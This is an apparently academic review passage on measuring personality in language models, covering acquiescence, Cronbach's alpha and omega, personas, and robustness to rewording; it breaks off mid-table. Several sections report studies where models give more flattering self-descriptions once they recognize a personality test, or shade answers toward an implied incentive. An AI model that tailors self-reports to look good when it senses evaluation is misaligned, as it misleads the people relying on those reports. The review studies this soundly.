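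In English, when the choice between labels became a yes/no question, the number of answers rejecting the first label rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The published counts don't really support the second half of that conclusion. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a model that accepts the first label should answer "no". All five models answered "no" to such questions less often than they chose the first label in the neutral version. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first label 2,129 times but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times. Braun compares these "no" answers with how often the models chose the second label, which is the opposite answer.

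Comparing answers with the same meaning shows that the models rejected the first label more often under both wordings, saying "no" to one question and "yes" to the other.

| English questions | Rejected first label, neutral | Rejected it, yes/no question | Rejected it, "disagree" question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,004 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,660 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 1,789 |
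| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,918 |

This looks more like a reluctance to endorse a proposed label than a preference for the word "no". Alternatively, the models may have favored the first label in the neutral version because it came first, an advantage that the yes/no questions removed. Neither explanation involves acquiescence. The questions had right answers and came from legal texts, so they are only indirect evidence about how the same models would describe themselves.

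Salecha and colleagues tested whether acquiescence explained the shift in GPT-4's scores with larger batches by rewriting the questionnaire in two versions, one with all items positively keyed and one with all items negatively keyed. The average shift towards the desirable end was 0.76 points with the first version and 0.37 with the second. A growing tendency to agree would push a trait's score in opposite directions in the two versions, so averaging the shifts cancels its effect and leaves about 0.57 points. Most of the shift therefore wasn't acquiescence, as long as GPT-4 understood the negatively keyed items about as well as the others.

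That remaining shift is social desirability, and the measurement model can't separate it from a trait. A respondent that picks the answers that look good agrees with "Make friends easily" and disagrees with "Avoid crowds", just as an outgoing one does. The effect changes sign with the item's key, so it shifts $\hat\theta$ and leaves $\hat b$ unchanged. Meyer and colleagues use this point to argue that social desirability can't be the source of the biases they found. But it also means that a language model with an estimated bias of zero and an estimated agreeableness of 4.5 may only be giving the answers that make it look good.

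## Reliability coefficients and the choice of respondents

Researchers also calculate reliability coefficients for language models, which requires answers from many respondents instead of one. *MindShift* (2025) reports values mostly around 0.8 for models on the scales of the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and treats them as evidence that the MMPI is a valid test of personality in models. What we can infer about a model from such a figure depends largely on who the respondents were.

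### Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega

Suppose a group of respondents answers the $k$ items of a scale. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of their scored answers to item $j$, and $\sigma_X^2$ the variance of their total scores. Cronbach's alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the totals is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is close to 1. If the items are unrelated, the two are equal, and alpha is 0.

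In an earlier example, three respondents answered two items, scoring 5 and 3, 4 and 2, and 3 and 1, so each respondent had an item spread of 1. Each item has a variance of 2/3, and the two variances sum to 4/3. The respondents' totals are 8, 6 and 4, with a variance of 8/3. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1, the highest possible value.

Four respondents who answer two items (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5) would all look very consistent by Jiang and colleagues' measure, because none of them has a spread above 0.5. But alpha is 0, because it measures only whether differences between respondents carry over from item to item, and here a respondent's answer to one item doesn't predict the answer to the other.

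If a single model gives one fixed set of answers, we can measure how much the answers vary across items, but we can't compute Cronbach's alpha. Running the same prompt a hundred times at temperature 0 doesn't help, because it produces a hundred identical answer sheets. Every variance across the sheets is then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

When the items have equal variances, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation $\bar r$:

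$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

With an average correlation of 0.2 between items, alpha is 0.50 for 4 items, 0.86 for 24 and 0.94 for 60. A long questionnaire can therefore have an excellent alpha even though its items are only weakly related.

McDonald's omega is based on a factor model, which assumes that an unobserved factor influences all the items on a scale. Each item has its own loading, which describes how strongly the factor influences it, so some items can reflect the trait more strongly than others. Omega is the share of the variance in total scores that the fitted factor accounts for. Some versions count only the broad factor and leave out narrower ones, such as facets. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* points out that omega approximates reliability only when the factor model describes the data acceptably.

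### Where the respondents come from

To calculate either coefficient for language models, researchers need answer sheets that differ. Raising the temperature produces surprisingly little variation. Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and most items got the same answer every time.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, had the same difficulty and created variation another way. They picked a question at random, filled in a random answer, and had the model answer the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in view. They did this 500 times for each of four models, using short scales about product recommendations on Amazon. Alpha ranged from 0.41 to 0.96. These coefficients mostly describe how a model continues from a random start. If the first answer is a 6 and the model keeps its later answers consistent with it, the items will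 correlate even if the model has no attitude to product recommendations.

A more common method is to use personas. The prompt describes a person, the model answers as that person, and each description counts as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues instead gave many models the same prompt and counted each model as one respondent. They prefer this method because people mostly use a model in its default state, but they accept that what should count as an individual model is an open question.

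When the respondents are separate models, Cronbach's alpha shows whether the differences between models hold across items. It is a property of the questionnaire and that group of models, so it can't be attributed to any one model.

With personas, alpha shows whether a model plays different characters coherently. It can't detect anything the model does equally under every persona. Suppose a model makes each character half a point more agreeable than the description warrants. As long as the ends of the scale don't cap any answers, every scored answer rises by half a point, no variance changes, and alpha stays the same. But this constant shift would be the best candidate for the model's own agreeableness.

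### Serapio-García and colleagues' 1,250 profiles

Gregory Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues made probably the most thorough case for these coefficients in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They took 50 short self-descriptions from a dialogue dataset, such as one by someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, and combined each with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. They used the resulting 1,250 profiles as respondents.

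Eighteen models answered the 300-item version of the IPIP questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity. The models saw one item at a time, so they couldn't copy their earlier answers. Serapio-García and colleagues accepted a scale as reliable only if the coefficients alpha, omega and Guttman's lambda-6 were all at least 0.70.

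The table shows results from the preprint for 11 of the models. Base models have learned only to continue text, while the others have had further training on instructions. The last two columns compare scores on the two Big Five questionnaires.

| Model | Alpha, range over five traits | Average correlation for the same trait | Lead over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
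| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
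| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction training made the biggest difference. Llama 2 70B's alphas were around zero or below, while the chat version's were all above 0.80. Among the instruction-trained models, larger ones usually had higher alphas.

GPT-3.5's alphas here are good to excellent, although its item spreads in Jiang and colleagues' study were as large as those of random answers. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. The results are compatible even apart from these differences, because a model can give very scattered answers about one trait and still raise or lower all of them together when the persona changes.

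PaLM 62B shows why one coefficient isn't enough. Its omega was above 0.99 on every trait, but its alpha was −0.55 for conscientiousness and −0.35 for openness. Anyone who calculated only omega would have called these answers almost perfectly reliable.

In addition to reliability, Serapio-García and colleagues require that a model's score for a trait such as extraversion on one questionnaire correlate strongly with its score for the same trait on the other, and more strongly than with its scores for other traits. On average across traits, the correlation must be at least 0.60 and exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40. GPT-3.5 easily meets the first threshold but not the second, because its scores for different traits correlate too strongly with each other.

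The researchers then checked whether the scores correlated with related qualities as they do in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. In a further experiment, they told four models how much of a trait to display and had them write social media posts. The questionnaire scores correlated at 0.67 on average with the personality that separate software inferred from the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. However, both the scores and the posts came from the same prompts, which named the trait.

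Response bias can't explain these alphas. The 300-item questionnaire has 60 items per trait, and at least 40% of them are keyed in each direction. If each profile had given the same answer to every item, alpha could not have exceeded 0.59. The instruction-trained models must have identified which items belonged together and which direction each was keyed.

That is good evidence that these models can portray a range of people coherently. It is much weaker evidence about the models' own traits, because the descriptions supplied most of the variation. A model that portrayed the same shy animal lover in both questionnaires would pass the correlation test whatever it was like without a description. Serapio-García and colleagues are fairly careful about this distinction and call what they measure "synthetic" personality in a model's outputs.

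The 1,250 profiles are also less independent than 1,250 people, because each description appears 25 times with different wording around it. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that this variation isn't random enough for conventional factor analysis, yet they use omega, which depends on a factor model.

### What persona coefficients detect and miss

Unlike the trait score, alpha detects random answering. *The Personality Trap* (2026) compares personas from five models with a baseline of random answers that had the same average scores as the original sample. For extraversion, alpha was 0.95 to 1.00 in the models' standard sets of personas and 0.03 in the baseline.

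Simulated people can produce a high alpha without resembling real people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares the two groups' answers about using PCs and mobile devices. Alpha was about 0.94 for the simulated people, within 0.02 of the human values, but their answers and total scores had only about half the variance of real people's. Alpha was similar because it depends on the ratio between these two variances, which were smaller by similar proportions.

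The missing variance was mostly at the bottom of the scale. Among people who hadn't used the internet in the past month, 78% of the answers about PCs were in the lowest category, compared with 17% for personas with the same background. The model was evidently poor at portraying someone who couldn't use a computer, and this didn't show up in alpha.

### High alphas with a poor factor model

Sühr and colleagues also gave models personas but reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Serapio-García and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, as 100 different characters, then fitted the factor models that psychologists use for people.

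The fit statistics included the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a factor model describes the answers than a model in which all the items are unrelated. By convention, a CFI of 0.95 or more is acceptable. The table shows averages over the five traits when each item was presented in a new conversation.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
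|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 personas | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

When the language models could see their earlier answers, alpha was between 0.72 and 0.94, above the usual 0.70 threshold for acceptable reliability, but every factor model still fit the data poorly.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha and omega mean nothing if the answers don't follow the factor model. Omega is the share of variance due to a factor, so it has no clear meaning without that model. They treat alpha as a special case of omega with even stricter assumptions. *Thinking thrice about sum scores* lists four conditions for alpha to equal a scale's reliability: a single factor underlies the items, the items' errors are uncorrelated, each item is linearly related to the factor, and all the loadings are equal.

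Other psychometricians reject part of this argument. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, alpha equals the reliability only under these conditions, but it is a useful lower bound without them. *To Check or Not to Check?* argues that alpha does not assume a single dimension, because Cronbach's derivation required only that the items represent a wider set of possible items.

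The human results also suggest that "nothing" is too strong. A factor model with one factor per trait doesn't fit people's answers acceptably either, and it fits those of GPT-4's personas almost as well. The difference is clearer when each trait has three facets, which improves the fit for people and worsens it for GPT-4. Christopher Soto and Oliver John, who designed the BFI-2, had also added a factor for acquiescence, and that model fitted people's answers well or nearly so. When Sühr and colleagues tried the same factor model on the language models' answers, the calculation reached no solution for any of them.

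The defense of alpha doesn't support the claim about traits, though. Alpha can reasonably estimate how dependable the total scores are even if they reflect several things or a response bias. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* describes internal consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure a single trait.

Llama 2's alpha of 0.85 is also odd because the BFI-2 has equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items, and Sühr and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers didn't separate the two kinds. After reverse scoring, this should make alpha low or even negative. They may have calculated alpha from the unreversed answers, in which case a tendency to agree with everything would have raised it.

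Mixing different kinds of respondents can also produce a high alpha. Carden, Camper and Holtzman (2018), in *Cronbach’s Alpha under Insufficient Effort Responding*, simulated ten respondents to a five-item scale. Six respondents' answers averaged about 2 and the other four's averaged about 4, but within each group the answers to different items were independent. Alpha was 0.13 in one group, 0.06 in the other and 0.87 for all ten together. A researcher who combined cheerful and gloomy personas could get a high alpha in the same way. It would reflect the difference between the two groups and would not show whether answers are consistent within either one.

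### How the keys affect alpha

In 2026, Meyer and colleagues compared reliability across 29 scales and tasks, with 56 models as the respondents. Five of the measures were the Big Five scales of the 300-item questionnaire, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some with questionnaires and some with choices between gambles. A choice task can have keys too, depending on which option is the risky one.

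Among models, the share of negatively keyed items in a scale almost completely predicted how reliable the scale looked. Across the 29 measures, that share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 among people.

On measures keyed almost entirely one way, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. These figures were higher than people's, and a psychologist would normally take them as evidence of a well-measured trait. On balanced measures, people's answers stayed clearly correlated, but the models' average correlation fell to about zero and their alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task.

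Three respondents are enough to show why. On a four-item scale, one answers 2 to every item, another answers 3 to every item, and the third answers 4 to every item.

| Positively keyed items | Always 2, scored | Always 3, scored | Always 4, scored | Totals | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8, 12, 16 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 10, 12, 14 | 0 |
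| 2 of 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12, 12, 12 | none |

The respondents in all three rows ignore the items. When all the items are positively keyed, a preference for high numbers raises every scored answer, so the items agree perfectly. With balanced keys, the preference raises half the scored answers and lowers the other half, so every respondent gets the same total.

Alpha is undefined in the last row because the totals don't vary. If the respondent that always answers 4 gives the last item a 5 instead, the totals become 12, 12 and 11, and alpha is −20. Alpha has no lower limit, and a negative value means that the covariance between items is negative on average.

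The same thing happens when respondents differ in both trait and response bias. With $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for the variances of trait and bias, as before, and $p$ for the share of positively keyed items, the average covariance between two items after reverse scoring is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + \frac{k(2p-1)^2 - 1}{k-1}\,\sigma_b^2.$$

The fraction in front of the bias variance is 1 when all the items are keyed one way and slightly below 0 when the keys are balanced. Balancing the keys therefore has little effect on the apparent reliability when a group varies mostly in the trait, as people do, but can remove nearly all of it when the group varies mostly in bias.

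On Johnson's 120-item questionnaire, the effect would be large enough to mislead most readers. Suppose each model in a group gave the same answer to every item, but the answer differed between models. Alpha for extraversion, where 18 of the 24 items are positively keyed, would be 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the people who took the questionnaire. Alpha would be 0.79 for agreeableness and neuroticism. It would be −5.2 for conscientiousness, which has 11 positively keyed items and 13 negatively keyed ones, and undefined for openness, which has equal numbers of each.

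Meyer and colleagues tested whether their result depended on how they asked the questions. They varied whether the models saw earlier items, whether answers were taken from the models' written responses or from their answer probabilities, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. Dividing the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09. The proprietary models were run in only one of these conditions, so the checks mainly cover downloadable models.

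The 29 measures differ in topic as well as in keying, and the differences in topic could account for some of the correlation. But the correlation was much weaker among people who took the same measures, which makes it hard to attribute the stronger correlation to topic alone.

Five of the balanced scales come from the questionnaire on which Flan-PaLM 540B's personas reached alphas of 0.95 to 0.98. With 60 items per trait, those alphas correspond to average correlations between items of roughly 0.24 to 0.45. When the respondents were separate models, the average correlation on the same kind of scale was about zero. The choice of respondents can explain the difference. A model may answer differently as an outgoing character than as a shy one, but when it has no character to play, it may differ from other models mainly in how it uses the response scale.

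### What to report with a coefficient

Any report of a reliability coefficient for a language model should describe the respondents, including how many are really distinct. For example, "1,250 profiles from 50 descriptions" is much more informative than "1,250 respondents".

It also needs the number of positively and negatively keyed items. If $m$ is the difference between those two numbers, a varied group of constant answerers would have an alpha of

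$$\alpha_0 = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{m^2}\right)$$

as long as $m$ isn't zero. Readers can then see how much reliability the keys could produce without any trait. An alpha of 0.88 on Johnson's extraversion scale would be unimpressive, because $\alpha_0$ is already 0.87. Researchers can go further by reporting the correlation between the positively and negatively keyed halves of the scale, or the estimates of trait and bias for each respondent.

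The average correlation between items is useful alongside alpha, especially for long scales. On a 60-item scale, an average correlation of only 0.05 gives an alpha of 0.76. Comparing the variance of the personas' total scores with the variance of people's would show whether the personas are too alike. If researchers report omega, they should also report how well its factor model fits.

Alpha doesn't show whether the same respondent would get the same score again. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports alpha and the retest correlation separately for 500 simulated respondents, each generated from a profile of trait levels. The respondents took each questionnaire twice at temperature 1, with only the random sampling changed, which is an easier test than changing the wording. The average correlation between their two sets of scores was between 0.63 and 0.69, depending on the model and questionnaire.

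Researchers who make a claim about the model itself should also publish its answers without a persona. Alpha can't be calculated from these answers, but they show the trait score and item spread of the model as most people use it.

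## Consistent answers that come from instructions, training or recall

Balanced items reveal a response bias, but they don't show whether consistent answers come from the trait or from something else. The prompt may describe a character to play, training may have favored answers that look good, or the model may have learned the questionnaire and its scoring from its training data. In each case, the model can agree with "Make friends easily" and disagree with "Avoid crowds", which gives a low spread and an estimated bias near zero.

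### Telling a model what to be

After measuring GPT-3.5's personality, Jiang and colleagues tried to change it with prompts. The simplest was one sentence telling the model that it was, for example, a conscientious person. For a stronger version, which they call personality prompting, they replaced the trait's name with descriptive words from psychological research and had GPT-3.5 write a short portrait of someone who fit those words. They then put the portrait before every test item. The table shows the score for each prompt's target trait, with the spread in brackets.

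| Target trait | GPT-3.5, no instruction | GPT-3.5, one sentence | GPT-3.5, portrait | Alpaca, no instruction | Alpaca, portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 (1.76) | 4.12 (1.13) | 4.54 (0.76) | 3.58 (1.08) | 3.92 (1.29) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 (1.52) | 4.96 (0.20) | 4.92 (0.28) | 3.75 (0.97) | 3.96 (1.10) |
| Extraversion | 4.00 (1.53) | 4.58 (1.15) | 4.58 (0.76) | 4.00 (1.00) | 4.25 (1.39) |
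| Agreeableness | 3.58 (1.22) | 4.46 (0.87) | 5.00 (0.00) | 3.50 (0.87) | 4.29 (1.37) |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.83 (1.62) | 3.75 (1.42) | 2.75 (0.88) | 3.46 (1.85) |

Given the portrait of an agreeable person, GPT-3.5 must have answered "Very Accurate" to all 7 positively keyed items and "Very Inaccurate" to all 17 negatively keyed ones. Those answers give an estimated trait level of 5 and an estimated bias of 0. If the criterion for personality is a low spread, this is the clearest personality in the paper, even though a paragraph of text produced it.

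The prompts were much less effective at raising neuroticism. The one-sentence prompt lowered the score from 3.12 to 2.83. The portrait raised it to 3.75, but the answers varied about as much as random ones would, with a spread of 1.42. A tendency to agree may also have contributed to that score, since always answering "Very Accurate" would give 3.83.

When given instructions, Alpaca answered less consistently. Its spread rose on all five traits and more than doubled on neuroticism. Without instructions, Alpaca had been the strongest example in favor of the criterion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not capture what a personality is, which is hard to reconcile with using Alpaca's low spreads as evidence that it has one.

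Consistency that comes from an instruction is easy to detect if the researcher can edit the prompt. Deleting the personality description, or replacing it with the opposite one, should change the scores. This check is harder on a finished product because the developer may have added instructions that users can't see.

It's debatable whether this consistency belongs to GPT-3.5 or to the character in the prompt. The argument for the character is that the prompt supplies the content. An actor who plays a kind doctor every night has shown that he can act, but he may or may not be kind himself. Jiang and colleagues disagree, describing the induced personality as one that GPT-3.5 "possessed but not expressed", since its training text came from many kinds of people. But they also prompted GPT-3.5 to write essays as people low in each trait. In this sense it possesses both agreeableness and its opposite,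 so we learn little about what GPT-3.5 is like from the claim that it possesses a trait.

A better argument for crediting the model with a personality is that people always meet it with some text in front of it. If a company ships an assistant with a fixed description, the model and description together behave like an agreeable respondent every time. The line between instruction and training is also blurry. In its first stage, *FATE-5* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and learns 64 strings of numbers that go where a written prompt would, in front of the text. It would be odd to count a personality as real if training had changed the weights but not if it had changed these numbers.

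Both sides can accept that GPT-3.5, when prompted with this portrait, answers as a very agreeable person would. Their arguments don't support a claim about GPT-3.5 under a different prompt, so the claim should specify both the model and the prompt.

We may learn more about a model from the characters it plays badly than from those it plays well. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) told four models to be high or low in a trait and had them choose what to do in everyday scenarios. When told to be high in a trait, the models averaged 85.6 out of 100, but only 72.3 for neuroticism and 79.8 for psychopathy. A tendency that persists despite a direct instruction is more likely to belong to the model than one that a single sentence can create.

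### Answers that look good

Jiang and colleagues' one-sentence prompts also changed traits they didn't mention. When the prompt said only that GPT-3.5 was an open person, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.83 to 4.79, its spread on that trait fell from 1.52 to 0.50, and its neuroticism score fell from 3.12 to 1.67. Being open to new ideas doesn't make anyone tidy or calm, but all of these changes make the character look better.

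Social desirability would produce this pattern. A keying analysis counts social desirability as part of the trait, so it can't distinguish a moderately agreeable model that favors flattering answers from a very agreeable one that doesn't. Adding more balanced items for the same trait doesn't help.

A trait and social desirability can lead to different answers on items where the flattering answer counts against the trait. One of Jiang and colleagues' agreeableness items is "Know the answers to many questions", which is negatively keyed. A respondent giving flattering answers would probably agree with it and lose points for agreeableness. Researchers can also compare scores across the five traits, since social desirability shifts them all in the flattering direction at once, or change how much the situation rewards looking good.

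Salecha and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this in language models by varying how many items a model saw at once. GPT-4's scores became more flattering on every trait when it saw 20 items at a time instead of one. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which would be a noticeable change in a person. The other models shifted in the same direction when they saw ten items instead of one, by between 0.12 points for Llama 2 and 0.67 for Llama 3.

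Salecha and colleagues think the models recognized the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did so 55% and 45% of the time. Seeing several items also lets a model match its answers to each other, which could explain part of the shift. But naming the test to GPT-4 and showing it a single item had about the same effect as showing it five.

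Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked*, an account from the institute where some of the researchers work, describes this as a desire to appear likable. But the models could give the same answers without such a desire if the text about personality tests in their training data contains many flattering answers.

The answers were also reliable by the usual standard. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for all 100 items together. A single dimension from bad to good would produce an alpha that high across five supposedly separate traits, although a long questionnaire also raises alpha. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) provides more direct evidence for such a dimension. It finds that one component accounts for 47.1% of the variance in models' scores across 45 questionnaires. Social desirability is only part of this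 component, which is also related to how readily a model describes itself as having experiences.

### Faking good and faking bad

To measure how easily people can distort their answers to a questionnaire, psychologists ask them to answer it first honestly and then in a way that makes the best possible impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) did this with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with Big Five levels set in advance.

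When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted every trait in the flattering direction for every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. Okada and colleagues then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate. The two statements described different traits but were almost equally flattering. For example, a pair might contain "Love to help others" and "Do more than what's expected of you". A respondent trying to look good has no obvious choice between them, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

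The paired format is therefore a good check for social desirability, but Okada and colleagues found that its scores matched the invented people's intended levels less closely. Most correlations were still at least 0.50, and some of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also supplied the desirability ratings used for matching, although the researchers compared these with human norms.

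This experiment shows that models can portray someone who is trying to impress, but not how much they do so when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, came closer to measuring this by only implying that certain answers would be advantageous. They tested seven models on about 1,000 scenarios for each of three darker traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one prompt, they promised that the answers were private. In another, they presented the test as part of an application to a psychological treatment center, and in a third, as an assessment for a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees.

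Most models gave less Machiavellian and narcissistic answers when applying to the treatment center. Most scored higher on both traits when applying for the leadership job, but these increases were less consistent. When Popa and colleagues changed the leadership prompt to ask explicitly for a ruthless profile, most models' scores for both traits rose by more than 70 percentage points. Since the models could evidently give such answers, the original hint may have had less effect because of training against antisocial answers or just because it was vaguer.

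A model that adjusts its answers to suit a job description isn't necessarily misreporting anything, since it may be playing the part of an applicant. The results are still evidence against treating one set of scores as a sign of a lasting trait, because a model could answer consistently within both the private version and the job application while describing a rather different character in each.

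### Whether a trained-in disposition counts

Developers train assistants to be helpful and pleasant, and Meyer and colleagues note that some publish detailed specifications of the personality they want. If that training works, a high agreeableness score is accurate. Agreeableness that comes from training can still be real, just as a person whose parents taught them patience can be truly patient.

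Lee and colleagues' definition of personality supports this reply. They define it as an enduring pattern of behavior and language, not as an inner mechanism that causes the pattern, so the pattern's origin doesn't matter. Their training results also count against the idea that training only makes models look good. Instruction training made Llama 2 much more agreeable but lowered its extraversion by 22.9 points and its openness by 8.2, two traits that people generally regard as desirable.

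The reply is right about origins, but it doesn't settle what training has instilled. Training could instill a disposition to treat people kindly, or a disposition to give kind-sounding answers on anything that looks like a personality test. Either would be real, but only the first is agreeableness. A model with the first should describe itself in much the same way whether or not it recognizes the test, and should also be kind when nobody is asking about kindness. GPT-4's scores depended a lot on whether it could recognize the test, so at least that part of its favorable profile looks more like the second disposition.

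### Knowing the questionnaire

A model that knows the scoring key could pick a level for each trait and answer every item to match. Its scored answers for each trait would then have a very low spread, because easy and hard items would get the same score. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for this kind of knowledge, using four published questionnaires on personality, values, morality and dark traits. The guessing figures below are for a questionnaire with five traits and a five-point scale.

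| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity, higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | – |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, an accuracy measure up to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing |
| Give the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing |
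| Answer so as to get a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing |

Han and colleagues count all five tasks as evidence of contamination, meaning that the questionnaires were in the models' training data. The last three are weak evidence, because anyone who reads English well can tell that "I'm outgoing and sociable" is about extraversion and that disagreeing with it indicates less of the trait. The models did much worse on the tasks that depend more on memory. On average, their attempts to reproduce items were no closer to the originals than a definition of the trait would have been. GPT-5 is an exception and seems to have memorized many of the items.

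Whether a model remembers the items or just understands them very well may not matter much for the consistency criterion, because either way it can work out what the test is measuring and answer accordingly. But a model that can do this may not do it. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, when told the trait, could correctly classify every item of a 120-item IPIP questionnaire as indicating a high or low level of it. In Jiang and colleagues' study, which may have used a different version of GPT-3.5, the model's answers to such items were about as scattered as random ones.

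Rewording the items can help show whether a model is recalling them or understanding them. When Salecha and colleagues paraphrased their questionnaire, the shift towards flattering answers was about as large as before, so it didn't depend on remembering the exact wording. But a paraphrased item still makes the trait it measures obvious. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote items to make it harder to tell what they measured, and the models' answers to items about the same trait or value became less consistent.

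That is some of the best evidence that recognizing the trait contributes to consistency. But disguising an item can also weaken its connection to the trait, which could explain the result instead. If people's answers to the disguised items stayed consistent while the models' didn't, recognition would be the more likely cause.

A model can't have memorized the wording of entirely new items, but it may recognize the trait they measure just as easily. Lee and colleagues expanded 71 published items into 8,000 scenarios with four possible actions each. In a sample of 200, two psychology professionals could tell with 97.5% accuracy whether an action indicated a high or low level of the trait. That is a sign of well-written items, but it also means a capable model could probably tell which level an action indicates.

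Testing a model on a different questionnaire has a similar weakness. *FATE-5* trains models on dialogue and on answers to two questionnaires, the original Big Five Inventory and Johnson's 120 items, then tests them on two others. Scores on the new questionnaires correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the intended trait levels, so the models hadn't just memorized answers to particular items. But one of the new questionnaires, the BFI-2, is an extended version of the Big Five Inventory, and both new questionnaires measure the same five traits as the training ones, with similar questions. A model that had learned to report a profile, without otherwise behaving like the person described, could match the intended trait levels on all four.

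## Whether the answers hold when wording, order or task changes

The item spread compares answers to different items on one answer sheet, while repeatability concerns the same item, or the same trait score, across several sheets. A model's answers can agree with each other on one sheet and change completely on the next. Conversely, a respondent that answers "Very Accurate" to everything is perfectly repeatable, but on a balanced scale its item spread is the largest possible.

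Song and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, expecting a trustworthy respondent to give the same answers either way. The models that passed mostly did so by giving one response to a large majority of the items, whatever the statement or the prompt. Answers that stay the same when the prompt changes are therefore evidence of a trait only if they also depend on the items' content.

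### One questionnaire in 2,500 settings

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of this kind with a favorable result, in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave four models the 44-item Big Five Inventory in every combination of five instruction templates, five item wordings, ten languages, five kinds of option label (such as "A, B" or "1, 2") and two scale directions, for a total of 2,500 settings per model. The temperature was 0, and the models saw 17 to 27 items at a time in random order.

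The table gives each model's average trait score, with its standard deviation across the settings in brackets. The last column gives the standard deviation between people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Between people |
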